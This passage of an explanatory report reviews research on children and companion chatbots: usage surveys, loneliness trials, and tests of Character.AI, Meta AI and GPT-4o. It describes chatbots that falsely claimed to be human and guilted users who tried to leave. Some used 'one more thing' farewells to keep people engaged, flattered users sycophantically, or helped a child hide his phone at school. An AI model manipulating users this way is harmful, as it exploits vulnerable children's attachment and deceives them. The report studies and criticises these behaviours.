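The 173 replies in the second group are the most directly relevant to dependence. In some, characters claimed to be human, demanded more of the child's time or said they felt abandoned. One researcher played Amir, a 14-year-old who had just moved to a new state and had no friends there. He told a character based on the superhero Gwen Stacy that he didn't need the other children at school because he had her. The chatbot replied that he didn't need validation from anyone else. When he suggested sneaking his phone into school so they could talk at lunch, the chatbot advised him on where to hide the phone.

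When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages prompting them to come back. A character playing Amir's adult stepsister sent several notifications, including one saying she was growing impatient. Another child's account received several emails after a conversation stopped. The researchers, who were adults and knew they were talking to chatbots, all said they felt some compulsion to keep chatting longer than they had planned.

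The test is strong evidence that Character.AI's safeguards failed for accounts registered to minors, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary teenager would get such replies. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, kept only the more responsive characters and did not say how many replies they had read. They also had no comparison, such as the same conversations on another app. ParentsTogether Action concluded that the platform is unsafe for anyone under 18, and readers can judge the individual conversations from the transcripts it published.

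Radesky helped the researchers sort the harms into categories and wrote comments for the published findings, so she was not an independent observer of this test. She did not mention that role when she described the test to the Senate.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues examined only the reply a companion gives when the user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of the six apps, and two people classified them.

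| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back. The apps' replies were real, but software wrote the users' side of the conversations, which the paper's abstract calls "1,200 real farewells".

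To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The abstract describes this as an increase of up to 14 times, which is true of the messages, but people stayed only about 80 seconds longer. The other tactics had smaller effects, but all of them kept people engaged more than the polite farewell did.

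Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", while the more forceful messages tended to provoke irritated replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The tactic seems to work even on people who barely know the chatbot, which is evidence against the idea that it relies on attachment.

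Another 1,137 adults read and rated these farewells. The clingy and coercive ones made people more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" farewell did not. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations could therefore drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one without noticing a problem.

In the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations. Their experiments included no teenagers, and they call for research on adolescents and on repeated use. Studies that follow users for weeks are a better guide to loneliness and dependence.

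### What companies knew and what they intended

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some testers said that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users who tried the new version liked it. The company later said that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus" of its work, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. This looks like carelessness about a foreseeable problem, because a company that wanted a flattering chatbot would have had little reason to withdraw one that users rated highly.

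The most damaging internal document is Meta's standards for what its chatbots could say, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. The standards permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and Reuters reported that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

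The document shows that people at Meta had considered romantic conversations between chatbots and children and had allowed them in writing. This is strong evidence that the company foresaw such conversations, which makes them hard to dismiss as glitches. But the rules set limits on content, and permitting romantic talk does not establish that Meta wanted children to become dependent on the chatbots, although romance is an obvious way for attachment to begin.

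Meta also heard about problems from outside the company. Common Sense Media tested Meta AI using teen test accounts and found that only about one in five conversations involving self-harm or suicide led to an appropriate crisis response. In one exchange, a tester posing as a 14-year-old described a month of extreme dieting, and Meta AI recommended weight-loss influencers. Torney saw this as the chatbot prioritizing engagement. The chatbot could equally have been just answering the question, which would be as dangerous for the child but weaker evidence of Meta's motives.

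Torney said that Common Sense Media shared its findings with Meta two business days before publishing them, and that only Meta's crisis communications team replied. After that, Meta could not say it was unaware of the failures.

The notifications are better evidence of intent than anything in a chatbot's conversations. A language model can produce a clingy sentence because it was trained on romantic fiction or users' ratings, without any employee planning it. But engineers have to build and switch on a feature that sends push notifications or emails to someone who has closed the app. When Character.AI's characters messaged supposed children to ask them to come back, the company had evidently chosen to send messages, though it may not have chosen the wording.

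That shows an intention to increase use, which Character.AI shares with most consumer apps. Showing an intention to make children dependent would take something like an internal plan or a target for attachment among minors. De Freitas and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the farewell behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, and whether designers know how common it is. Flourish's score of zero shows that a companion app can let people leave, but Flourish differs from the others in several ways, including being a wellness app run by a company with a legal public-benefit purpose.

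Intent may matter less to lawmakers than to a company's critics, since a duty of care like KOSA's depends on whether harm was foreseeable. The GPT-4o episode and the published findings about farewells gave companies warning of such harm, whatever their designers originally intended.

### What companies have changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to steer its models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. It also promised more safeguards for honesty. Torney credited the company with starting to build ways to intervene when a young user is in crisis.

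Character.AI introduced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, including limits on what they could type and what characters could reply. In March 2025 it added a weekly activity report for parents. ParentsTogether Action ran its test after both changes. Its researchers found that the filters blocked some sexual messages but let the surrounding conversations continue, and that a teenager had to set up the parents' report separately. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* also easily got around Character.AI's protections for teenagers. After the ParentsTogether test, the company removed characters imitating Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan, which it said users had created. It has since stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, so minors can no longer officially use the product in the way the researchers tested it.

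Meta said repeatedly that it had fixed the problems Common Sense Media found, and at the end of August 2025 it announced changes to how its chatbots respond to teenagers. Torney said Common Sense Media's testers were still getting harmful replies about eating disorders on 12 September, four days before the Senate hearing. At that time, teenagers and their parents could not turn off Meta AI in Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook.

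Companies have also released much newer models since Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and others of that generation. Their figures describe the chatbots that people were using around the time of the hearings, and newer models could be more or less sycophantic. Testing them would be fairly simple because the researchers have published their questions and scoring method. They would like regulators to require such an audit before a company releases a new model.

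## How do children use chatbots, and do they take them for friends?

Most American teenagers use chatbots, mainly to find information, do schoolwork or have fun. Between about one in ten and one in three, depending on how researchers ask, use them for company or to talk about feelings. Few children seem to think a chatbot is human, but many think a talking machine might have feelings or could be a friend.

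### How many children use chatbots

The most reliable figures for teenagers come from a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, in September and October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% of them ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". About three in ten use one daily, including 16% who use one several times a day or almost constantly. Pew drew the sample from a panel recruited mainly through randomly chosen home addresses, and the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points.

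ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot among teenagers, with 59% using it. Only 9% use Character.AI, the one companion product among the six chatbots Pew asked about. Character.AI's share is 14% in households earning less than $75,000 a year and 7% in richer ones. Pew did not ask about Replika or smaller companion apps, so the share using any companion app could be higher. But Pew ran its survey before Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, so fewer teenagers may use it now.

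*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what teenagers in the same survey do with chatbots. Of these teenagers, 57% had used them to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). About half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, compared with 64% of teenagers who said they did.

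The newest survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), also covers younger children. A polling company questioned 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 67% had used a chatbot, and that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had. The survey gave only general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as examples, so it cannot show how many children used companion apps.

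### What the 72% figure counts

Torney told the Senate in September 2025 that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. The day before, Keesing and Sunderland (2025), policy specialists at the campaign group Issue One, had cited the same figure in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* without explaining what counted as a companion.

The figure comes from Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Before answering, the teenagers read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Its examples were Character.AI and Replika, but ChatGPT and Claude could also count if someone used them as companions. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. It listed chatting about "anything on your mind" as one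 activity, so a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT what it thought of a football match could reasonably have reported using a companion.

Common Sense Media's 72% for companions is higher than Pew's 64% for chatbots of any kind, even though companions are only one kind and Pew ran its survey about five months later. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap. Common Sense Media counted teenagers who had tried a companion even once, while a teenager who had tried a chatbot and given up might tell Pew that they don't "ever use" one.

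The samples also differed. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 341 of the 1,060 teenagers came from a panel that was not randomly selected. People who sign up for such panels may spend more time online than others, and weighting the answers does not always correct for that.

Some teenagers may also have misunderstood the question. Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, wondered whether some had confused companions with the models that power them, such as ChatGPT, but he still thought it likely that many used companions (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*).

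News reports added to the confusion. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) correctly said that the definition included tools like ChatGPT, but Futurism said that the definition excluded general-use chatbots. Anyone who read only Futurism's account would think that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used something like Character.AI, eight times the share that Pew found for Character.AI itself.

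Robb and Mann found that 52% of teenagers used AI companions regularly, which they defined as at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily. When asked how they used or saw companions, 46% of teenagers chose "as a tool or program" and 9% chose "as a friend or best friend". Teenagers could choose more than one answer, so some may have chosen both.

| What the researchers counted | Ages | Share of all children surveyed | Source |
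|---|---|---|---|
| Has ever used a companion, including ChatGPT used as one | 13–17 | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| Uses a companion at least a few times a month | 13–17 | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| Uses a companion every day | 13–17 | 13% | Robb and Mann |
| Uses or sees a companion as a friend or best friend | 13–17 | 9% | Robb and Mann |
| Uses a companion for romance or flirting | 13–17 | 8% | Robb and Mann |
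| Ever uses Character.AI | 13–17 | 9% | Faverio and Sidoti |
| Has used a chatbot for casual conversation | 13–17 | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 13–17 | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Has discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 9–17 | about 32% | Common Sense Media |

The 9% who see a companion as a friend are more relevant to the hearing's claims about attachment than the 72%. The United States has around 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so 9% would be nearly two million teenagers.

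In Robb and Mann's survey, 67% of teenagers rated conversations with companions less satisfying than those with real-life friends, 21% rated them about the same, and 10% rated them more satisfying. This result is widely repeated as a third of teenagers finding companions as satisfying as their friends. Klein's article said that about one in three users found companions *more* satisfying, which is three times the survey's figure. The percentages cover all 1,060 teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion and could only guess. Among those who had used one, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions.

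### Taking problems to a chatbot

In 2025 surveys, Pew found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and Robb and Mann found that 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

The 2026 survey found a much higher figure. Of the children who used AI, 37% had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which is about 32% of all the children surveyed. Use may have grown, but the question was also broader. A 12-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend has discussed a personal problem, but might not call it emotional support. Most of the children who discussed feelings or problems with AI did so only occasionally. Among all AI users, 5% did so daily and another 8% weekly. Some 48% of users aged 16 and 17 had done so, compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12.

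When Common Sense Media asked whom children would go to first with their feelings or problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. This fits Radesky's statement that lonely children turn to AI, although most lonely children would go to a person first.

A third of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, about half of them only once or twice. Robb called the finding worrying but said he was not "ringing the doomsday bell yet".

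In the 2026 survey, 11% of children who used AI agreed that it sometimes understands them better than most people do. The figure was 25% among those who had discussed their feelings with AI, and 22% among those who found it hard to make friends. These children may have gone to AI because they already felt misunderstood, so the figures do not show that AI drew them away from people.

Common Sense Media also reported "AI dependency" in 29% of users. A child could qualify by finding homework hard without AI or by expecting a month without it to be difficult. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for algebra might meet both conditions without being emotionally dependent on it.

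Among children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Chatbots did not necessarily fail the other 61%, because many children's problems do not call for a counsellor.

### The voice assistant study

In her testimony, Radesky gave these figures from the 2021 study of what 6- to 10-year-olds thought of voice assistants:

- 93% thought they were smart
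- 65% thought they could be a friend
- 48% thought they would be good to spend time with when lonely
- 46% thought they could think
- 41% thought they could learn
- 41% thought they could be trusted with a secret
- 21% thought they had feelings

Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch asked children about the mental, social and moral qualities of a voice assistant they already knew. Voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, answer spoken questions, play music and set timers. The study came out the year before ChatGPT, so it could not have measured beliefs about today's chatbots.

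The figures may understate what children believe now. A 2021 voice assistant could not discuss a bad day at school for an hour, and it did not usually say that it missed anyone. The Character.AI characters in the ParentsTogether test did both, and some also claimed to be human. A child who thought a voice assistant could be a friend would have more reason to think so of these characters.

The study's findings could also overstate what teenagers who use companion apps believe, since those teenagers are older than the children in the study and may know more about software. Young children sometimes say yes to please the adult asking the questions. Some of their answers may also mean very little, because adults call their phones smart too.

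Although 65% of the children thought the assistant could be a friend, only 21% thought it had feelings. If the same children answered both questions, at least 44% thought it could be a friend but did not think it had feelings. Many of them, then, could call something a friend without thinking of it as a person.

### What newer studies find

Researchers at Duke University compared children's views of Alexa and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that does not talk. Young children thought Alexa had emotions and a mind, but did not think the Roomba did. Flanagan, one of the researchers, told Duke University that the difference had something to do with Alexa's "ability to communicate verbally". Chatbots are much better at conversation than Alexa was, which is another reason to suspect the 2021 figures are too low for them.

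The children also said it was wrong to hit or yell at either machine, even the vacuum cleaner, which they did not think could feel much. A child's kindness to a machine is therefore weak evidence that the child thinks it has feelings.

The University of Edinburgh's *Children may overestimate smart speakers’ abilities, study finds* (2024) reported that about two in three pupils in a Scottish study thought smart speakers might have feelings or could make decisions. This is a looser test than asking whether a device *has* feelings, so the result does not show that such beliefs have tripled since 2021. Newser's *Kids Have a Shaky Sense About Alexa's Feelings* reported that 80% of the children classified the devices as artificial intelligence and 1% called them human.

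The older children were more sceptical than the younger ones on one question but less sceptical on another. Live Science reported that 37% of 11-year-olds thought it would be wrong to throw away a broken Alexa, compared with 68% of 8-year-olds. But 73% of the 11-year-olds thought Alexa would feel left out if people excluded it from a conversation, compared with 38% of the 8-year-olds. Older children may better understand how it feels to be left out and apply that to the machine.

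Adults may not differ much from children in how human they find voice assistants. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* asked both groups whether Alexa seemed like a real person and found no significant difference in their answers. But the estimate was imprecise, and the data would also fit a considerable difference in either direction.

### What children get wrong about ChatGPT

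Radesky also cited a 2024 study by Belghith and colleagues of middle schoolers (roughly 11 to 14 years old). It is closer to the subject of the hearing because it concerned ChatGPT. According to Radesky, the pupils mistakenly believed that ChatGPT is always correct, that it can understand hidden context and that it has a gender. She did not say how many pupils held each belief.

Only the belief about gender implies that ChatGPT is something like a person, and even that one may not, since people also call ships "she". The other two are mistakes about what the software can do. They could still be dangerous, because a teenager who thinks ChatGPT is always correct may follow its advice about medication or dieting.

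The 2026 Common Sense Media survey found similar overconfidence. Asked whether AI can tell true things from false ones, 42% of children said it can and 35% said it can't, which the survey counted as the right answer. That marking is rather strict, since current chatbots can identify many false statements, though not reliably. Forty percent also believed that AI is responsible for what it says. This is a clearer mistake, and it could lead a child to trust a chatbot as they would an adult who is accountable for bad advice.

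### Knowing it is a machine and bonding anyway

Children can feel close to a chatbot even when they know it is software, just as people routinely become attached to other things they know are not real, such as characters in novels. An adult or a notice on the screen might correct a child who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but a child who already knows it is software would learn nothing new from the notice.

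Keesing and Sunderland cited a 2025 survey of 2,000 British parents in which six in ten worried that their children believed chatbots were real people. The survey measured parents' fears, and the Scottish children's answers about smart speakers suggest that those fears may be exaggerated. But a chatbot that claims to be human is more likely to fool a child than a smart speaker is, so the 1% may be too low for companion apps.

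There is better evidence that children become attached to chatbots while knowing that they are programs. It includes the gap between the "friend" and "feelings" answers in the 2021 study and the 9% of teenagers who see an AI companion as a friend. One child in the 2026 survey wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend," using the product's name and presumably knowing that it was a program.

Twenge's worry about children's first relationships and Radesky's worry about attachment therefore do not depend on children being confused about what a chatbot is. The evidence that chatbots blur the line between people and machines is strongest for children's feelings and trust, and there is only weak evidence that children think someone is really there.

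### AI toys

On the day of the hearing, Cantwell and Klobuchar sent their letter about AI toys to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that deals with dangerous products. The Senate Commerce Committee press release included no figures or source for its claim about what children believe about chatbots in toys.

The claim is plausible. The Duke study suggests that speech leads young children to think a machine has a mind, and a talking toy also has a face, a name and a body they can hug. Children with these toys may be younger than those in the 2021 study, and less able to tell a recorded or generated reply from a living companion's.

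Toys also make children's beliefs harder to measure, because children have always pretended that toys are alive. A 5-year-old who says that a teddy bear is sad may know that it is stuffed. If the bear can answer back, researchers cannot tell from a yes-or-no question about friendship whether the child is pretending or believes the bear is alive.

The usage surveys also provide little information about toys. Pew's youngest respondents were 13 and Common Sense Media's were 9, so neither survey would include a 4-year-old with a talking bear. The definition of AI that Common Sense Media showed to children also did not mention toys.

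## Are companion chatbots worse for children than social media?

Twenge worried more about companion apps than social media, but she conceded to Cantwell that there was less research on AI. That is still true. Most experiments on companion chatbots have lasted a month or less and tested adults, whereas researchers have followed thousands of children's social media use for years. The two groups of studies also measure different things, so comparing their results cannot show which technology is worse.

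### What would settle the question?

Whether companion chatbots are worse than social media depends on what "worse" means. Companions might do more harm to each child who uses them while social media does more harm overall, because far more children use it. Companions might also be harmless for most teenagers and dangerous for a few. Twenge did not say which of these she meant.

The most direct test would be a trial that randomly assigned teenagers to spend the same amount of time each day with a companion chatbot, on social media or on something neutral, such as puzzles. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average at the start, including in how lonely they were. After several months, researchers would compare the groups' moods, friendships and ability to handle disagreements.

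An ethics board would probably not let researchers give 13-year-olds an app suspected of encouraging self-harm. Researchers could instead ask a randomly chosen half of existing users to stop for a while. They could also study sudden changes, such as Character.AI's decision to stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats. If the app had been keeping teenagers away from their friends, its heaviest teenage users should have started seeing their friends more after the change.

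### The argument about growing up

Radesky and Twenge relied less on experiments than on an argument that teenagers learn to have relationships largely by getting things wrong. A boy whose joke falls flat sees his friends' faces and adjusts, and a girl who quarrels with her best friend works out how to apologise. Radesky called these experiences "social friction".

A companion chatbot offers company without most of that friction. It is available at any hour, never gets bored and usually takes the user's side. A teenager who finds people difficult may take a problem to the chatbot instead of a friend. Radesky warned that teenagers who avoid being vulnerable with other people will "lose practice" in the experiences that build trust. If their social skills fall behind as a result, they will find people harder to deal with and the chatbot more attractive.

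Ha and colleagues call this substitution "relational displacement", according to ASU's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). They argue that teenagers who avoid difficult conversations with friends, family or partners may not develop skills that help protect them from depression, anxiety and loneliness.

The argument is a reason to think companions are worse for children than social media, because a companion replaces the other person in a friendship. Social media can make friendships crueller or shallower, but the friends are still people who can disagree, lose interest or feel hurt.

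However, the argument fails if companions mostly fill time teenagers would have spent alone or watching videos. Most teenage companion users in Robb and Mann's survey still spent more time with friends than with companions. Some teenagers might even rehearse with a chatbot, for example by drafting an apology they then make in person.

To confirm the argument, researchers would have to show that teenagers who start using companion chatbots later see their friends less and handle conflict worse than similar teenagers who do not use them. If heavy users' friendships developed normally over two or three years, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

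Companions are also less agreeable than those making the argument assume. Some of the characters that researchers tested sulked, begged or claimed to feel abandoned when the user wanted to leave. A child who spends months with such a character may get plenty of practice in giving in to guilt.

### Why a correlation cannot show direction

In a hypothetical school of 100 pupils, 20 are lonely. Companion chatbots have no effect on anybody there, but lonely pupils are more likely to try them. Twelve of the 20 lonely pupils use one, compared with 16 of the other 80.

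A researcher surveying the school will find that 43% of companion users (12 of 28) are lonely, compared with 11% of the other pupils (8 of 72). Users are nearly four times as likely to be lonely, even though the app made nobody lonely. The results would be the same if the app had caused the loneliness, or if bullying had caused both the loneliness and the app use.

Surveying the same pupils again a year later lets the researcher see which change came first. But it cannot rule out that something else between the surveys, such as a parent's illness, caused the changes. A randomised trial deals with this problem because such events should be equally common in every group.

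### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Radesky's evidence on loneliness came from a trial of adults by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. The participants were 40 years old on average, and about 70% had never used a companion app.

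The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, they reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent.

The team later revised *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the new abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The first version had adjusted its comparisons for the time people spent chatting, which could have biased them because the assigned chatbot affected that time. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text.

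The revised abstract kept the finding that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. In the first version, heavier users were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people and were more dependent. These links were small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence.

Nobody assigned these people to use ChatGPT heavily, so this part of the study has the same weakness as the school survey. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier by the fourth.

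The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the groups, but Fang and colleagues pointed out that holidays or the season could explain these changes. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Parents can therefore learn little from the results about a 14-year-old who talks to a romantic character for three hours every night.

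### Do companions relieve loneliness?

People often feel less lonely immediately after talking to a companion chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after a daily chat for a week. Their average score was 36.64 before a chat and fell by 7.61 points, about a fifth, afterwards. The drop generally shrank over the week. The paper suggests that participants may have found the study's daily check-ins caring, so the chatbot may not have caused all of their improvement over the week.

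Trials that compared a chatbot with another activity for several weeks found less benefit. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which psychologists at the university randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a bot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend.

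Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, although students reported less negative mood after chatting than after writing. Students were also more likely to keep texting a human partner after the study ended than to keep using the chatbot.

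Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students more often showed empathy in return when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggested that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. This fits Radesky's argument, since a chatbot does not need a friend in the way another teenager does. But Li based her explanation on patterns in the conversations, and the trial did not test it separately. The researchers stressed that they had not shown that chatbots make people lonelier.

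*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

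Companion chatbots may be more useful to people with few alternatives. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, noted that university students have many chances to meet people and that isolated elderly adults might benefit more. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. But among those users, the people more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The researchers surveyed people only once, so neither result shows whether using AI affected their loneliness.

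Most teenagers spend their days with other teenagers, so the UBC students are probably a better guide to them than pensioners are. A teenager too ill to attend school may have more in common with an isolated adult.

### Following users for a year

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users in the first survey tended to still be heavy users in the second, when heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The researchers attributed the lower well-being mainly to heavy users spending less time with other people.

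The estimated link was small. Each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being, a difference few people would notice in themselves.

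The study's title states that companionship "predicts" lower well-being through less human contact, but the researchers measured contact with people only in the final survey. They cannot tell whether heavy chatbot use reduced that contact or people with less company turned to the chatbot. Nearly 63% of the original participants dropped out, and happier people and heavier users were less likely to return. A statistical correction may not have removed all of the resulting bias.

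*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that social chatbot use and loneliness each influence the other. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The researchers called their analyses exploratory and urged caution.

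Researchers have also looked for changes in what users write. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* described an analysis of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. After that first mention, the users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers compared them with similar Reddit users, but people may still first mention Replika when their lives are getting worse, and those who discuss it on Reddit may be unusually attached to it.

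Yutong Zhang, who led the Character.AI research, compared AI companionship to a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The comparison fits the experiments fairly well, because people felt better after a chat but were no less lonely weeks later. It is much less certain whether AI companionship makes people want human company less.

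### What researchers know about teenagers

In September 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues) reviewed the research. Most studies had surveyed people only once, and long-term evidence on adolescents' anxiety and depression was "especially limited".

One study followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged about 13 on average. Those who were anxious or depressed were more likely to become dependent on AI later, partly because they used it to escape their feelings or to find connection. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. This is evidence against the idea that AI drives teenagers' distress, but the study measured dependence on AI in general, so it could have missed a harm specific to companion apps.

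What people use AI for also seems to matter. Nagata and colleagues found that poorer mental health was most closely linked to using AI for social or emotional needs. Using it for learning was generally either unrelated to poor mental health or linked to better mental health. Much of this research involved university students, and those who sought comfort from AI may have been unhappy already.

The best experiment on younger teenagers compared two ways a chatbot can talk. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each child, two conversations in which a pupil complained that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. The other was supportive but reminded the pupil that AI does not have feelings.

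More children preferred the chatbot that said it cared, while parents were more likely than their children to prefer the one that was open about being a machine. Children felt emotionally closer to the first chatbot (3.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.83 for the second) and trusted it more. Those who preferred it had weaker relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children.

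That result supports Radesky's expectation that lonely teenagers would be drawn to companions. It does not show that companions harm them, because the children only read short conversations and the researchers did not follow them afterwards.

The conversations also suggest that a warm chatbot doesn't necessarily keep a child away from people. Both chatbots encouraged the pupil to talk to the classmates who had ignored them. Real products may be less helpful. Nagata and colleagues cite a test in which 90% of companions and emotionally supportive chatbots backed a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. Lawmakers who accept the argument about social friction might therefore care more about how a chatbot responds to such a plan than about whether it sounds friendly.

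### The evidence on social media

Radesky cited a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. It used data from a large US study of children's development to track symptoms of addictive social media use, such as finding it hard to stop. As Radesky summarised it, roughly 40% of those aged 11 to 15 showed a worrying pattern over time. Their risk of suicidal behaviour was more than twice that of children with few symptoms.

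In her opening statement, Cantwell treated this association as causal, saying that addiction "doubles their risk". She also told Radesky that "you found" the result, although Radesky was citing other researchers. Addictive use may well contribute to suicidal behaviour, but a desperately unhappy child may also scroll compulsively to escape, and taking away that child's phone would not solve the original problem.

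In a 2026 diary study, Van der Wal and colleagues asked 479 teenagers to report their social media use and well-being every day for 100 days. According to Radesky, time on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube had the most negative links with that day's well-being. The links were less negative for Snapchat and WhatsApp, which teenagers use mainly for messaging.

The researchers compared each teenager's days with that same teenager's other days. A difficult family or an anxious personality therefore cannot explain the result, since neither changes much from day to day. A bad day at school could still explain it if it led a teenager to use TikTok that evening. Radesky's summary gives no figures for the size of the links.

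A study of 11,876 American children, reported by Neuroscience News, provides stronger evidence on whether social media use precedes depressive symptoms or follows them. When children used more social media than was usual for them, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later. Depressive symptoms did not predict later social media use. The links were small, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two intervals where they appeared. Some other change in the children's lives could still have caused both the heavier use and the symptoms.

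This is the reverse of the result for the Chinese adolescents, whose distress came before their dependence on AI. The long-term evidence from young people about what came first is worse for social media than for chatbots. That makes it harder to present Twenge's ranking as settled science, although these are only two studies and they measured different things.

### Twenge and her critics

Scientists still disagree about how much harm social media does. Twenge points to the timing of the decline in teenagers' mental health and to surveys in which heavy users, especially girls, are much more likely to be depressed than light users.

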